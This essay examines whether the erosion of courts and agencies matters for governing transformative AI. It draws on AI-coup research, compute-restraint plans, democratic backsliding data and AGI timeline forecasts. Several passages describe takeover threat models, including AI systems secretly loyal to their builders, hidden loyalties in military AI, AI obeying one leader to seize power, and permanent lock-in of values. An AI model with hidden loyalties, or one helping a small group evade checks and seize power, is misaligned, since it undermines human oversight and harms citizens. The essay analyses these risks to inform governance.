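Enforcing the rule on companies takes customs officers, inspectors, prosecutors and judges. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and a rich company can contest every penalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that a chief executive could meanwhile hide economic power in subsidiaries and in firms owned by allies. If the inspectors have left or the judges give in to pressure, the state cannot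 enforce the rule.

The government also has to obey its own rule. Its military may want an exemption for secret data centres, and its leader may want an AI system that never refuses an order. Courts, legislative committees, auditors and civil servants who are free to object can make both harder to get. If they are weak, the rule binds everyone except the people with the most power to misuse AI.

Promises to other states depend on skilled inspectors, complete records and a commitment that survives the next election. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires verification between states, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Even an honest government must be able to prove to its rivals that it has no large stock of hidden chips. A leader who ignores domestic law gives rivals a reason to doubt his word, though perhaps not a decisive one. Barnett cites the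 START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The Soviet Union did so without having independent courts. For verification between states, losing the experts who can run inspections may therefore do more damage than losing judicial independence.

The probabilities of completing these steps multiply. If a government has a 90 percent chance of managing each of the five, given that it has managed the ones before, its chance of managing all five is 59 percent. If erosion cuts any one of those chances to 60 percent, the total falls to 39 percent. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic supports a good defence of the irrelevance argument for rules that need all five steps. If one step is hopeless, say because rival powers will never accept inspections, the total is zero, and eroding the government's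 ability to manage the other four makes no difference. The defence doesn't cover rules that need fewer steps. A government can require companies to report accidents, or forbid its police to use AI against opponents, without any treaty.

### Abilities that are hard to get back

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. The answer depends on the kind of restraint. Barnett analyses a demanding kind, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and check on one another. The plan targets training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

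Barnett then identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; a new and much cheaper way of building AI appears; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | States lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
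| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; companies gain too much influence; states refuse verification; threats against violators lack credibility |

The decline of a government's own courts and agencies is not among the fifteen problems. It mostly affects the reversible ones, since a skilled and independent state is better placed to monitor chips, resist company pressure and carry out its threats. But erosion could still do permanent harm. In Barnett's map of how the problems cause one another, both failed monitoring and refused verification can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted such a model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come to about one terabyte for the top openly available systems, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. An agency could therefore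 recover fully from a few bad years and still find that a developer had built a dangerous model in the meantime.

Delay makes it harder to control AI by inspecting chips, even if no disaster occurs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, then after three years at the slow rate, training an equally capable model in the same amount of time would take about 3,700 of the same chips, which inspectors could still hope to find. At the fast rate, it would take less than one. Because the estimates differ by a factor of twenty, a three-year gap in enforcement might only make inspection harder, or it might end this form of control altogether.

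Barnett offers no probabilities and concedes that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return lie. The analysis also matters less to anyone who would rather govern AI through legal liability or company reports, which need less thorough monitoring. A state able to find every large cluster of chips and question every leading researcher would itself be very powerful.

### A successor who inherits the machinery

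Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, studies what happens when a well-meaning government brings AI into its own administration and then leaves office. Officials can't simply let a language model decide who gets a permit, because its output is uncertain and they must be able to defend the decision in law. So they surround the model with thresholds, standard reasons, records and checks, which mark each proposed action as "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the boundary between the two the alignment surface. (The term has nothing to do with giving AI the right goals.)

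Peterson's mathematical model has three stages:

1. Laws, budgets and staffing fix the safeguards.
2. Institutions under pressure to save time and money choose how much AI-assisted review to adopt. Its scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through it. Its codification, s, is how standardised and repeatable the review is.
3. A new executive takes over, who may be a democrat or an autocrat.

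As an agency sends more decisions through the system, it tends to codify more of them. Human reviewers can examine only a limited number of doubtful cases, so the agency has to leave fewer decisions to individual judgement.

An autocrat can then escape the limits on power in two ways. One is overt abuse, in which plainly illegal acts go unstopped, and it succeeds with probability F<sub>0</sub>. The other is erosion within the rules, in which officials draft an order in a legal grey area and revise it until the review no longer flags it. This works with probability 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>, where μ = μ<sub>0</sub> + ηxs, μ<sub>0</sub> is the vulnerability without AI-assisted review, and η is how easily insiders can exploit the review, given the safeguards. The probability that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (1 − F<sub>0</sub>)e<sup>−μ</sup>.

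The main result is that standardising the review can first reduce the danger and then increase it. Peterson gives no numerical estimates, so the table uses invented values. It assumes that 80 percent of decisions go through the system, that μ<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 and η is 0.5, and that overt abuse becomes harder as codification rises, quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Codification (s) | Overt abuse succeeds | Erosion within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
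|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 33% | 34% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% | 40% |

Early codification helps a lot because good records expose clearly illegal acts. Later codification does little more to expose them, but makes it steadily easier for insiders to learn where the legal boundary is.

In the model, institutional erosion matters because it weakens safeguards. Peterson distinguishes three: limits on how many versions of an order officials can submit, separation between the people who review an order and those who carry it out, and courts or other bodies that can reverse a bad order quickly. If erosion weakened these enough to double η from 0.5 to 1, the autocrat's chance of success would rise from 30 to 43 percent with codification at 0.5, but only from 17 to 19 percent if a tenth of decisions went through the system. The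 increase in this example is about six times as large in the government that relies heavily on AI. Someone who expects AI to spread quickly through government therefore has more reason to worry about those safeguards.

Damage may also persist after its cause is gone. In an extension of the model, a budget crisis pushes a government to adopt more AI-assisted review than it would normally choose. After the crisis, a later democratic government starts to undo the risky parts, but stops once further repairs no longer seem worthwhile. The system can then remain riskier than that government would have accepted if it had started afresh.

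Peterson's results depend on the model's assumptions. More precise rules might shrink the legal grey area, and Peterson shows that the reversal disappears if they do so fast enough. The model also concerns a government's use of AI, and is little help in understanding its control over AI companies. Formal work like this can still correct careless inferences, such as that more auditing always makes a state safer. To learn whether the real effect is closer to two percentage points or thirteen, researchers would have to compare agencies after changes of government. Peterson predicts that more of the new executive's contested actions will pass procedural checks where AI-assisted review is broader and more standardised.

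### Too little state or too much

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are in balance. On one side of the corridor is the absent Leviathan (Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state), which is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. On the other is the despotic Leviathan, which is strong enough to suppress everybody else. Few societies have entered the corridor and stayed, and Bullock and colleagues fear that AGI could push them out on either side.

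A society moves towards the absent Leviathan if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than within government. People could use it to build financial structures, false identities and means of communication that officials can't see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners might also overwhelm regulators.

The drift towards despotism comes from easy monitoring. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, which it had learned from human drivers. Police usually overlook this at an empty junction, but software makes every instance visible. Bullock and colleagues warn that AGI could extend such perfect enforcement to much of life and give the people who control it a detailed view of everyone else.

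Erosion can shift the balance between state and society in either direction. The state becomes less able to monitor and act when a regulator loses its specialists, and society becomes less able to resist the state when courts lose their independence. These losses might partly cancel out, because a leader without competent staff would struggle to rule as a tyrant, so even the sign of d is debatable. But this protection lasts only as long as competent staff have to be human. A leader who has driven out the experts and taken control of the courts could later buy software to do the experts' work, and the courts would still lack independence.

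The corridor is a metaphor, and Bullock and colleagues don't measure its width or say where any country stands in it. They say the right balance differs between societies. So the framework can explain why both kinds of loss matter, but a government can't use it to determine how much monitoring of AI chips would be too much.

### When rulers need fewer people

One forum commenter dismissed institutions, arguing that AI will free the powerful from needing other people. Davidson and colleagues examine this change in detail. Today, even dictators depend on people who might refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often decline to join coups, civil servants resign or leak information, and employees report their bosses. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies.

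In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote about much more capable future AI systems that could outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They describe three dangers: AI systems that replace people in their jobs and openly obey one leader, systems that are secretly loyal to whoever built them, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful systems. Any of these could let a few people seize power without persuading many others to help.

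Replacing people takes time, though, and somebody has to approve it. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential orders first, with minimal checks on legality. Journalists protest and officials resign. The plan goes ahead because the courts, under pressure from the president, allow it. An independent court might have blocked it, and a legislature with its own technical staff might have insisted on different instructions before the systems went into use.

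Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to think such checks would help even though a determined leader could try to remove them first. A government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and powerful people who would lose information or authority have a motive to resist. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would seize power if they had the chance but wouldn't work for years to create it. Their report makes no claim about how common opportunists are and puts no probability on a coup, so it helps explain how checks could work but not how much they would reduce the risk.

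The outcome could also be permanent. Davidson and colleagues draw on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argued in 2023 that AGI would make lock-in technically feasible. Human regimes lose control when rulers die, heirs disagree or guards change sides, whereas AI systems could in principle preserve the same values or institutions indefinitely. Lock-in requires a lot of power, however. Rulers who controlled only one country might face outside interference, unless countries had agreed to leave one another alone and locked in that agreement too.

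If lock-in is possible, aligning AI first and repairing institutions later becomes a much riskier plan. A damaged court can normally recover under a better government, but after lock-in a better government may never come. Erosion would then be irrelevant only if the condition of institutions affected neither who ends up in control nor what they lock in.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry, but one that doesn't require a coup or anyone intending harm. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, but also because states need people. Governments paid for schools and extended rights when they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Governments that need their citizens less, such as those funded by oil revenue, tend to listen to them less. If AI does most of the work, generates most of the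 tax revenue and staffs the police, the influence citizens have from being needed fades in every country, and states that hold back from using AI this way fall behind their competitors.

The change could look like progress. Kulveit and colleagues imagine crime and petty corruption falling and public services improving, while votes and protests gradually lose their effect. Oversight boards might keep meeting without any real control over the AI systems that carry out policy.

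The forum commenter's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because citizens could use their remaining bargaining power to secure formal rules, such as a share of the income from AI or limits on automated policing. The pessimistic reading is right only if no such rule could last once citizens lose that power. It may still be right, since Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

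### Theories on which erosion would not matter

Perhaps AI will replace whatever capacity governments have lost. A regulator that lost half its specialists in 2025 might, a few years later, rent AI systems that do their work better. Bullock and colleagues make a strong case that AGI could expand state capacity, since it would be faster, cheaper and better than officials at most tasks. For example, the US tax agency relies on an automated system to audit poorer workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. A more capable system could also audit the complicated returns of the rich. With similar improvements, an AI regulator could read every safety report and test every model.

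However, the same paper says that these improvements depend on the rule of law, transparency, democratic accountability and an organisation able to use AI's output. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation by Barwahwala and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise concludes that adoption in government depends on redesigned organisations, shared data and accountability structures.

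For this theory to make erosion irrelevant, AI would have to be rebuilding the damaged agencies before the decisive choices about AI itself are made. That leaves little time, because a system good enough to rebuild a regulator may be close to the kind of system the regulator was supposed to control. Someone would also have to vet the system. An agency with no experts left might have to trust the company that supplied it, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a company far ahead of its rivals could be the only one with the expertise to check its own systems. Most importantly, the damage would have to be a loss of skill, which AI can supply. Better software doesn't restore a court's lost independence, and a leader with tireless and obedient AI staff has less need to listen to the court.

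Another theory is that AI will move too fast for any government. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies. They think such systems could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Even well-functioning legislatures and courts don't work at that speed.

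But rapid AI progress alone does not make institutional erosion irrelevant. Suppose a strong government takes six months to pass and enforce an emergency rule and an eroded one takes three years. Both fail if they have only three months, and both succeed if they have five years, but erosion decides the result if they have between six months and three years. Strong institutions can also act before an emergency, for example by tracking advanced chips while a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Erosion is irrelevant only if the time available almost certainly falls outside that range and nothing useful can be done in advance.

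A few people inside AI companies could also decide the outcome. They choose which goals to train into a system, how carefully to test it and whether to release it, and outsiders may learn of a choice only after it has become irreversible. Davidson and colleagues think the crucial time to prevent hidden loyalties in military AI may be while developers are still using the systems internally, long before any military buys them.

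Erosion of the state still matters even if companies play a large role. In the five-step example, erosion cut a government's chance of success from 59 to 39 percent. If companies' own decisions determined the outcome nine times out of ten, erosion would still lower the chance of a good outcome by about 2 percentage points, twenty times the d of 0.1 points in the earlier worked example. For the reduction to be only 0.1 points, companies would have to determine the outcome in 99.5 percent of cases. Their decisions would also have to be free of outside influence, but governments are customers of these companies, can require them to report what they build, and can protect whistleblowers.

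In the last theory, present institutions are part of the problem. Bullock and colleagues think existing political institutions, from administrative agencies to representative democracy, may be inadequate for governing superintelligent AI. Procedures meant to prevent abuse also slow useful action, and a company with good lawyers can exploit them. If governing AI requires new institutions quickly, preserving the old ones might do more harm than letting them decay.

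This would make erosion harmless, or even helpful, if erosion removed the obstacles and left the ability to build something better, but there is little reason to expect that. Bullock and colleagues recount that when industrialisation overwhelmed nineteenth-century governments, free societies responded with social insurance, labour protections and modern administrative agencies. Designing and running these took capable officials. A legislature reforms an institution when it replaces a slow approval process with a faster one and gives the new office experts and legal authority. But if experts leave and court orders are ignored, the slow process may well remain, with nobody able to run or replace it.

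## Cross-country records: how long democratic decline lasts, set against AI forecasts

A court or agency damaged in 2025 may still be impaired when the important decisions about transformative AI are made. That depends on how long such damage lasts and how soon the AI arrives. Political scientists have more than a century of records on democratic decline and recovery, while AI forecasters have much less evidence and their predicted dates differ by decades.

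The political records cover democracy through elections, courts, legislatures and the press, but they don't cover state capacity, such as how many people in a given agency can test an AI model. A country might hold free elections again within a year and still need ten years to replace the specialists it lost.

### How researchers measure decline

The largest collection of ratings comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Each year it asks experts on each country's politics, many of them academics, to rate features such as government censorship of the media or the legislature's readiness to investigate the executive. Typically five or more experts rate each feature independently. V-Dem combines these ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they need, such as a free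 press. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive, so it comes closer to measuring institutional erosion as a whole.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025 and 18 that are becoming more democratic. They call the decline autocratisation, which is broader than democratic backsliding because it includes military coups and dictatorships becoming more autocratic. The world's average Liberal Democracy score, weighted by population, has dropped 30 percent from its 2003 peak and is back at its 1978 level. The drop is smaller if every country counts equally, at 10 percent from a 2012 peak, which returns the average to its 1995 level.

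In a commentary for the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. The simple average of countries' Liberal Democracy scores fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 during 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, has similarly mixed findings. More countries declined than advanced for the eleventh year running, but 81 percent of the indicators across all countries didn't change. The report is particularly concerned about the rule of law, and names the United States as the most prominent example of its weakening.

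The United States is the main exception to this pattern of slow change. Its Liberal Democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. V-Dem has 25,464 yearly country scores going back to 1789, and only 36 show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The 2025 U.S. score is uncertain, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below the 2024 estimate.

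Much of the fall came from weaker congressional limits on the president. On the same scale, the score for legislative limits fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial limits fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Elections did not contribute to the fall, because V-Dem rates them only in election years and the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote. The 2026 scores will include November's midterms.

### A dispute about the ratings

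Other indices also show American democracy declining in 2025, but by much less than V-Dem's 24 percent. According to figures compiled by Pew Research Center, the advocacy organisation Freedom House lowered its US score from 84 to 81 out of 100, a fall of about 4 percent, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, a fall of about 3 percent. The scales measure somewhat different things, so the percentages needn't match, but how severe the decline looks depends heavily on which index is used.

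All three indices also rely heavily on expert judgement, so they could agree on the direction because experts share the same mistake. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They gathered indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become gloomier because so many people were writing about the decline of democracy, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that experts notice but simple counts don't capture. Little and Meng conceded that they couldn't rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence didn't establish it.

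Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators mostly concern elections and leave out much of democracy. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had grown harsher over time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In their 2026 commentary, V-Dem's four principal investigators, including Knutsen, report that the average quality of elections in countries that still hold them has been roughly flat over the past decade, and Little and Meng's indicators show much the same. The decline in V-Dem's electoral index began with freedom of expression and association, which raters have to judge, and a later part of it comes from coups, which anyone can count.

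For AI, a few countries matter more than the world average, above all those that host the leading developers or make the most advanced chips. Little and Meng never denied that democracy had declined in particular countries. Some of the evidence for decline in the United States doesn't depend on ratings. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025 and 49 laws passed by Congress, most of them on minor subjects. Such counts can confirm that power moved towards the president, but they can't settle whether the decline was 3 percent or 24 percent.

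### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* is the main study of recovery. In it, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) look for what they call democratic turnarounds, in which a country declines and then improves as part of the same struggle. They use the Electoral Democracy Index and these rules:

1. A decline begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and must add up to at least 0.10.
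2. An improvement of at least 0.10 must follow, beginning no more than five years after the decline ends.
3. If the final score is within 0.10 of the starting score, the country has returned to its earlier level. Otherwise it has ended up substantially better or worse.

Between 1900 and 2022 they find 98 turnarounds in 65 countries.

| Period | Declines that had ended | Turned around | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
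| Before the mid-1990s | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| Since the mid-1990s | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% |

In an update that runs to 2023, Nord (2025) counts 102 turnarounds among 198 declines, or 52 percent.

The 70 percent figure is encouraging, and Nord, Altman and colleagues repeat it when discussing what might happen in the United States. But it excludes the 40 declines still going on at the end of 2022. If none of those turned around, the recent share would be 32 out of 86, or 37 percent. That assumption is too pessimistic, but excluding the ongoing declines makes the share look too high, because declines that end quickly are counted sooner than those that drag on.

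Of the turnarounds, 93 percent restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. But under the third rule, a country that ends 0.09 below where it started counts as restored. The American fall on this index in 2025, from 0.84 to 0.74, was about 0.10, so a country could count as fully recovered with most of a loss that size still in place.

Speed seems to matter in reversing democratic decline. According to a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, countries that recovered halted their decline within about four years of its start, on average, and reversed it within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Nord and Lindberg infer that opponents of the decline need to act within one electoral cycle.

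In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr (2025) think that this research makes recovery look much sturdier than it is. They point out that more than half of the U-shaped turnarounds since 1900 began and ended in countries that weren't democracies. So they count only countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, and ask whether the recovery lasted five years. About 82 percent of recoveries did before 1994, but nearly 90 percent have failed since then. The two that lasted were in Malawi and Mali, and both countries had stopped being democracies again by the sixth year.

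Their numbers are small and not quite consistent. They count 21 such recoveries after 1994, but five ended in 2022, too recently to judge. Two successes among the other 16 would make the failure rate 87.5 percent rather than the 89.5 percent they report, which hardly changes the conclusion. Their test is also strict, because a recovery fails if the score falls by more than 0.05 within five years, half the drop that Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues require to call something a decline. Since Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues use a loose definition of a restored democracy and this study uses a strict definition of a lasting one, the actual durability of recoveries probably lies between the two findings.

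Events since January 2025 support the pessimists' view. V-Dem's policy brief listed Brazil, Poland and the United States as recent democracies that had declined without breaking down, and the Maldives and Zambia as countries that had recovered after a breakdown. Within a year, the United States had its steepest democratic decline on record, and V-Dem again classified Zambia as an autocracy. The recovery in the Maldives had already ended.

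Bianchi and colleagues studied 30 cases from 1990 to 2022 and give three reasons why democratic recoveries fail. Loyalists of the old government stay on in courts and agencies and block repairs. The new leaders often find the enlarged powers they inherit useful. And foreign support for democracy has weakened, while voters have become more tolerant of authoritarian methods.

### Poland and Hungary

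Poland is a good test of how far a capable and fairly rich democracy can recover after voters remove the government that weakened it. The Law and Justice party took office in 2015, packed the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and gave a minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters. It lost its majority in 2023 to a broad coalition under Donald Tusk. Poland's Liberal Democracy score has since risen by 0.228, the second-largest gain among the ten recoveries that Nord and colleagues list as under way. At the end of 2025, ten years after the decline began, the score was still below its 2015 level.

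Censorship and pressure on journalists eased fairly quickly, because a new government can simply stop doing these things. The Tribunal has been much harder to repair. Its judges obstructed Tusk's attempt to depoliticise the media, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked two bills parliament had passed to overhaul the Tribunal. Karol Nawrocki, also backed by the party, won a five-year term as president in June 2025. Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, so much of the legal repair may have to wait until after 2030.

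Tusk could have moved faster by ignoring the Tribunal. But as Bianchi and colleagues describe, a government that breaks the law to remove its predecessor's loyalists teaches its successors that they can do the same.

In Hungary the damage is much older, but the new government has more legal power to undo it. Viktor Orbán governed for sixteen years, rewrote the constitution and placed allies in posts with long terms, such as the twelve-year terms of Constitutional Court judges. Many of his laws need a two-thirds majority to change. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated him and won such a majority, so it can lawfully make changes within months that Tusk can't make at all. But the same majority would let it keep the powers Orbán built up, a temptation that Bianchi and colleagues blame for many failed recoveries. The decline had also lasted well over a decade, longer than almost any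 from which a democracy has fully returned. V-Dem's published ratings stop at the end of 2025, so they can't yet show whether Hungary will be an exception.

In both countries, appointments and entrenched laws have outlasted the government that made them. A researcher who wants to know whether damage to American institutions will last should therefore look at who holds long-term posts and what it takes to replace them, as well as who wins the next election.

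### When transformative AI might arrive

None of the leading forecasts predicts exactly when AI will transform the economy and society. They concern narrower milestones, which differ from one another.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives one of the earliest dates for minimal AGI, meaning an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In November 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 above 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional estimate, according to the Digg report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Such a system could still take years to spread through factories, hospitals and ministries.

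Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a more demanding standard that requires a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he expects AGI within two to three years. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have good information but also an interest in sounding confident.

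The longest timelines come from an outside panel, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026. The panel forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in prediction contests. These dates assume that it happens this century, and would be later if they allowed for the chance that it doesn't. The milestone is also far harder to reach than Legg's, because a single profession in which AI lagged would delay it, so part of the gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts is due to their predicting different things.

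The panel answered in April and May. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. It did not estimate when transformative AI would arrive. If the faster pace continued and applied to everything that matters, progress a forecaster expected to take ten years would take five. But much important work isn't well specified, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

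### Will the damage still be there?

A simple model can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that AI arrives at a constant rate h and a damaged country recovers at a constant rate r. The chance that AI arrives before the country recovers is then AI's share of the combined rate, h/(h + r).

If an event has a constant yearly rate, the median wait for it is about 0.69 divided by that rate. A median wait of 3 years for AI gives an arrival rate, h, of 0.231, and a median wait of 10 years for democratic recovery gives a recovery rate, r, of 0.069. The chance that AI comes first is h/(h + r), or 77 percent. If the median wait for AI is 24 years, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts, h falls to 0.029 and the chance falls to 29 percent.

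Ten years is an assumption, but research on recovery makes it reasonable. About half of all declines are reversed, and democracies that haven't recovered within a decade seldom do, so half have probably recovered by around ten years. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Median time until AI | Recovery takes 5 years | Recovery takes 10 years | Recovery takes 20 years |
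|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 years | 63% | 77% | 87% |
| 10 years | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 24 years | 17% | 29% | 45% |

These percentages affect d, the amount by which erosion lowers the chance of a good transition to transformative AI. Suppose erosion would lower this chance by 0.1 percentage points if it lasted until AI arrived, and by nothing if the country had recovered. The expected reduction is then 0.077 points if AI is 3 years away and 0.029 points if it is 24 years away. Long timelines make present damage less important, by a factor of between two and three in this example. But the irrelevance and swamping arguments require d to be close to zero, and long timelines don't reduce it that far.

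The model is probably too optimistic about distant dates. It assumes a constant recovery rate, so a country still damaged after ten years is as likely to recover in the eleventh year as it was in the first. V-Dem's record suggests that this chance falls over time. If half of all damaged countries never recovered and the other half took a median of 5 years, the chance that damage remains when AI arrives would rise from 77 to 81 percent if AI is 3 years away, and from 29 to 59 percent if it is 24 years away.

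Relapse has a similar effect. If recovered countries fall back at a rate q, the chance that a country is damaged when AI arrives is (h + q)/(h + q + r). If the median time to both recovery and relapse is ten years, the chances are again 81 and 59 percent. The dispute between Nord's group and Bianchi's therefore matters little to someone who expects AI within three years, but it does matter to someone who expects it around 2050, for whom whether recoveries last is more important than how soon the present damage is repaired.

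Short AI timelines also leave less time for new damage. According to Nord and Lindberg's brief, 54 percent of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, which implies a risk of roughly 2 percent a year for the average democracy. At that rate, a healthy democracy has about a 6 percent chance of starting to decline in the next 3 years and a 38 percent chance in the next 24. Someone with long timelines thus has less reason to worry about a particular agency's losses in 2025 and more reason to support lasting protections, such as the provisions in Germany's constitution that set out the structure of its constitutional court.

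A shorter AI timeline also leaves less time for prevention and repair. If a programme immediately halved the median recovery time from 10 years to 5, it would reduce the chance that damage outlasts the wait for AI by 14 percentage points on the 3-year timeline and 12 on the 24-year one, so it would be about equally useful on both. But if the programme took four years to have any effect, AI would arrive first in 60 percent of cases on the short timeline and only 11 percent on the long one. Forethought's advice about leverage under different timelines is based on the same point.

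The arithmetic treats recovery as a single event, but Poland's press has recovered while its Constitutional Tribunal still hasn't. It also treats the arrival of AI as a single date. Many important decisions, such as what safeguards developers must have or who may give orders to a military AI system, will come before AI has transformed anything. If those decisions come two years before the forecast date, a three-year forecast leaves one year for repair, and the chance that the damage remains rises from 77 to about 91 percent.

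The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI and political recovery don't affect each other. A government could use AI to watch its opponents or flood voters with propaganda, which would slow recovery just as AI was becoming more capable. AI could also delay recovery by causing an economic crisis that voters blame on a new democratic government, or speed it by helping journalists and courts uncover abuses. The historical recovery rates come almost entirely from a world without such systems, so they are least reliable for the years just before transformative AI arrives.

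## Cross-country records: whether democratic decline weakens what governments can do

A government can become less democratic without getting worse at collecting taxes, inspecting factories or enforcing technical rules. If this is what usually happens, there is much less reason to think that backsliding makes governments worse at controlling dangerous AI, and a defender of the irrelevance argument could say so while granting that democratic damage lasts for years. The danger of lock-in would remain.

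### Measuring capacity apart from democracy

Many ratings of good government mix competence with democracy, so they can't be used to test whether one affects the other. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), built an index of state capacity that leaves out how a country chooses its rulers. They gathered 21 indicators of three kinds of capacity: extractive (raising taxes), coercive (controlling territory and enforcing the law) and administrative (carrying out policy through skilled officials and good records). The indicators include how often a country holds a census and the share of its tax revenue that comes from income taxes, which require far more record-keeping than import duties.

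No single indicator measures capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman treat each one as an imperfect measure of a hidden quantity. In their model, an indicator equals c + λy + ε, where y is the country's capacity that year, λ is how closely the indicator follows capacity, c is a constant and ε is error. They also tried models with two or three hidden quantities, but only the single-quantity model gave stable results. They conclude that the three abilities depend on one another in practice, so a state that is strong in one usually has some strength in the others.

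The scores run from −2.31 to 2.96 and cover 1960 to 2015. Singapore is among the 25 highest in 2015, which suggests that the index doesn't simply measure democracy. Hanson and Sigman also checked it against an experiment in which other researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to return them. Among countries of similar income, those that scored one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and did so about 69 days sooner.

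The index has two drawbacks for judging present damage. As of November 2025, its scores ended in 2015, according to *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a catalogue entry from the Swedish research institute QoG, so they miss the recent declines in Poland and the United States. The scores also describe each state as a whole, so a country could lose every official who knows how to test an AI model without a noticeable change in its score.

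### A relationship shaped like a J

Whether backsliding reduces a government's competence may depend on how democratic the country is to begin with. Bäck and Hadenius (2008), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, followed countries over time and found that becoming slightly more democratic reduced administrative capacity in very authoritarian countries, made no difference in the middle of the scale, and strongly raised capacity in countries that were already highly democratic.

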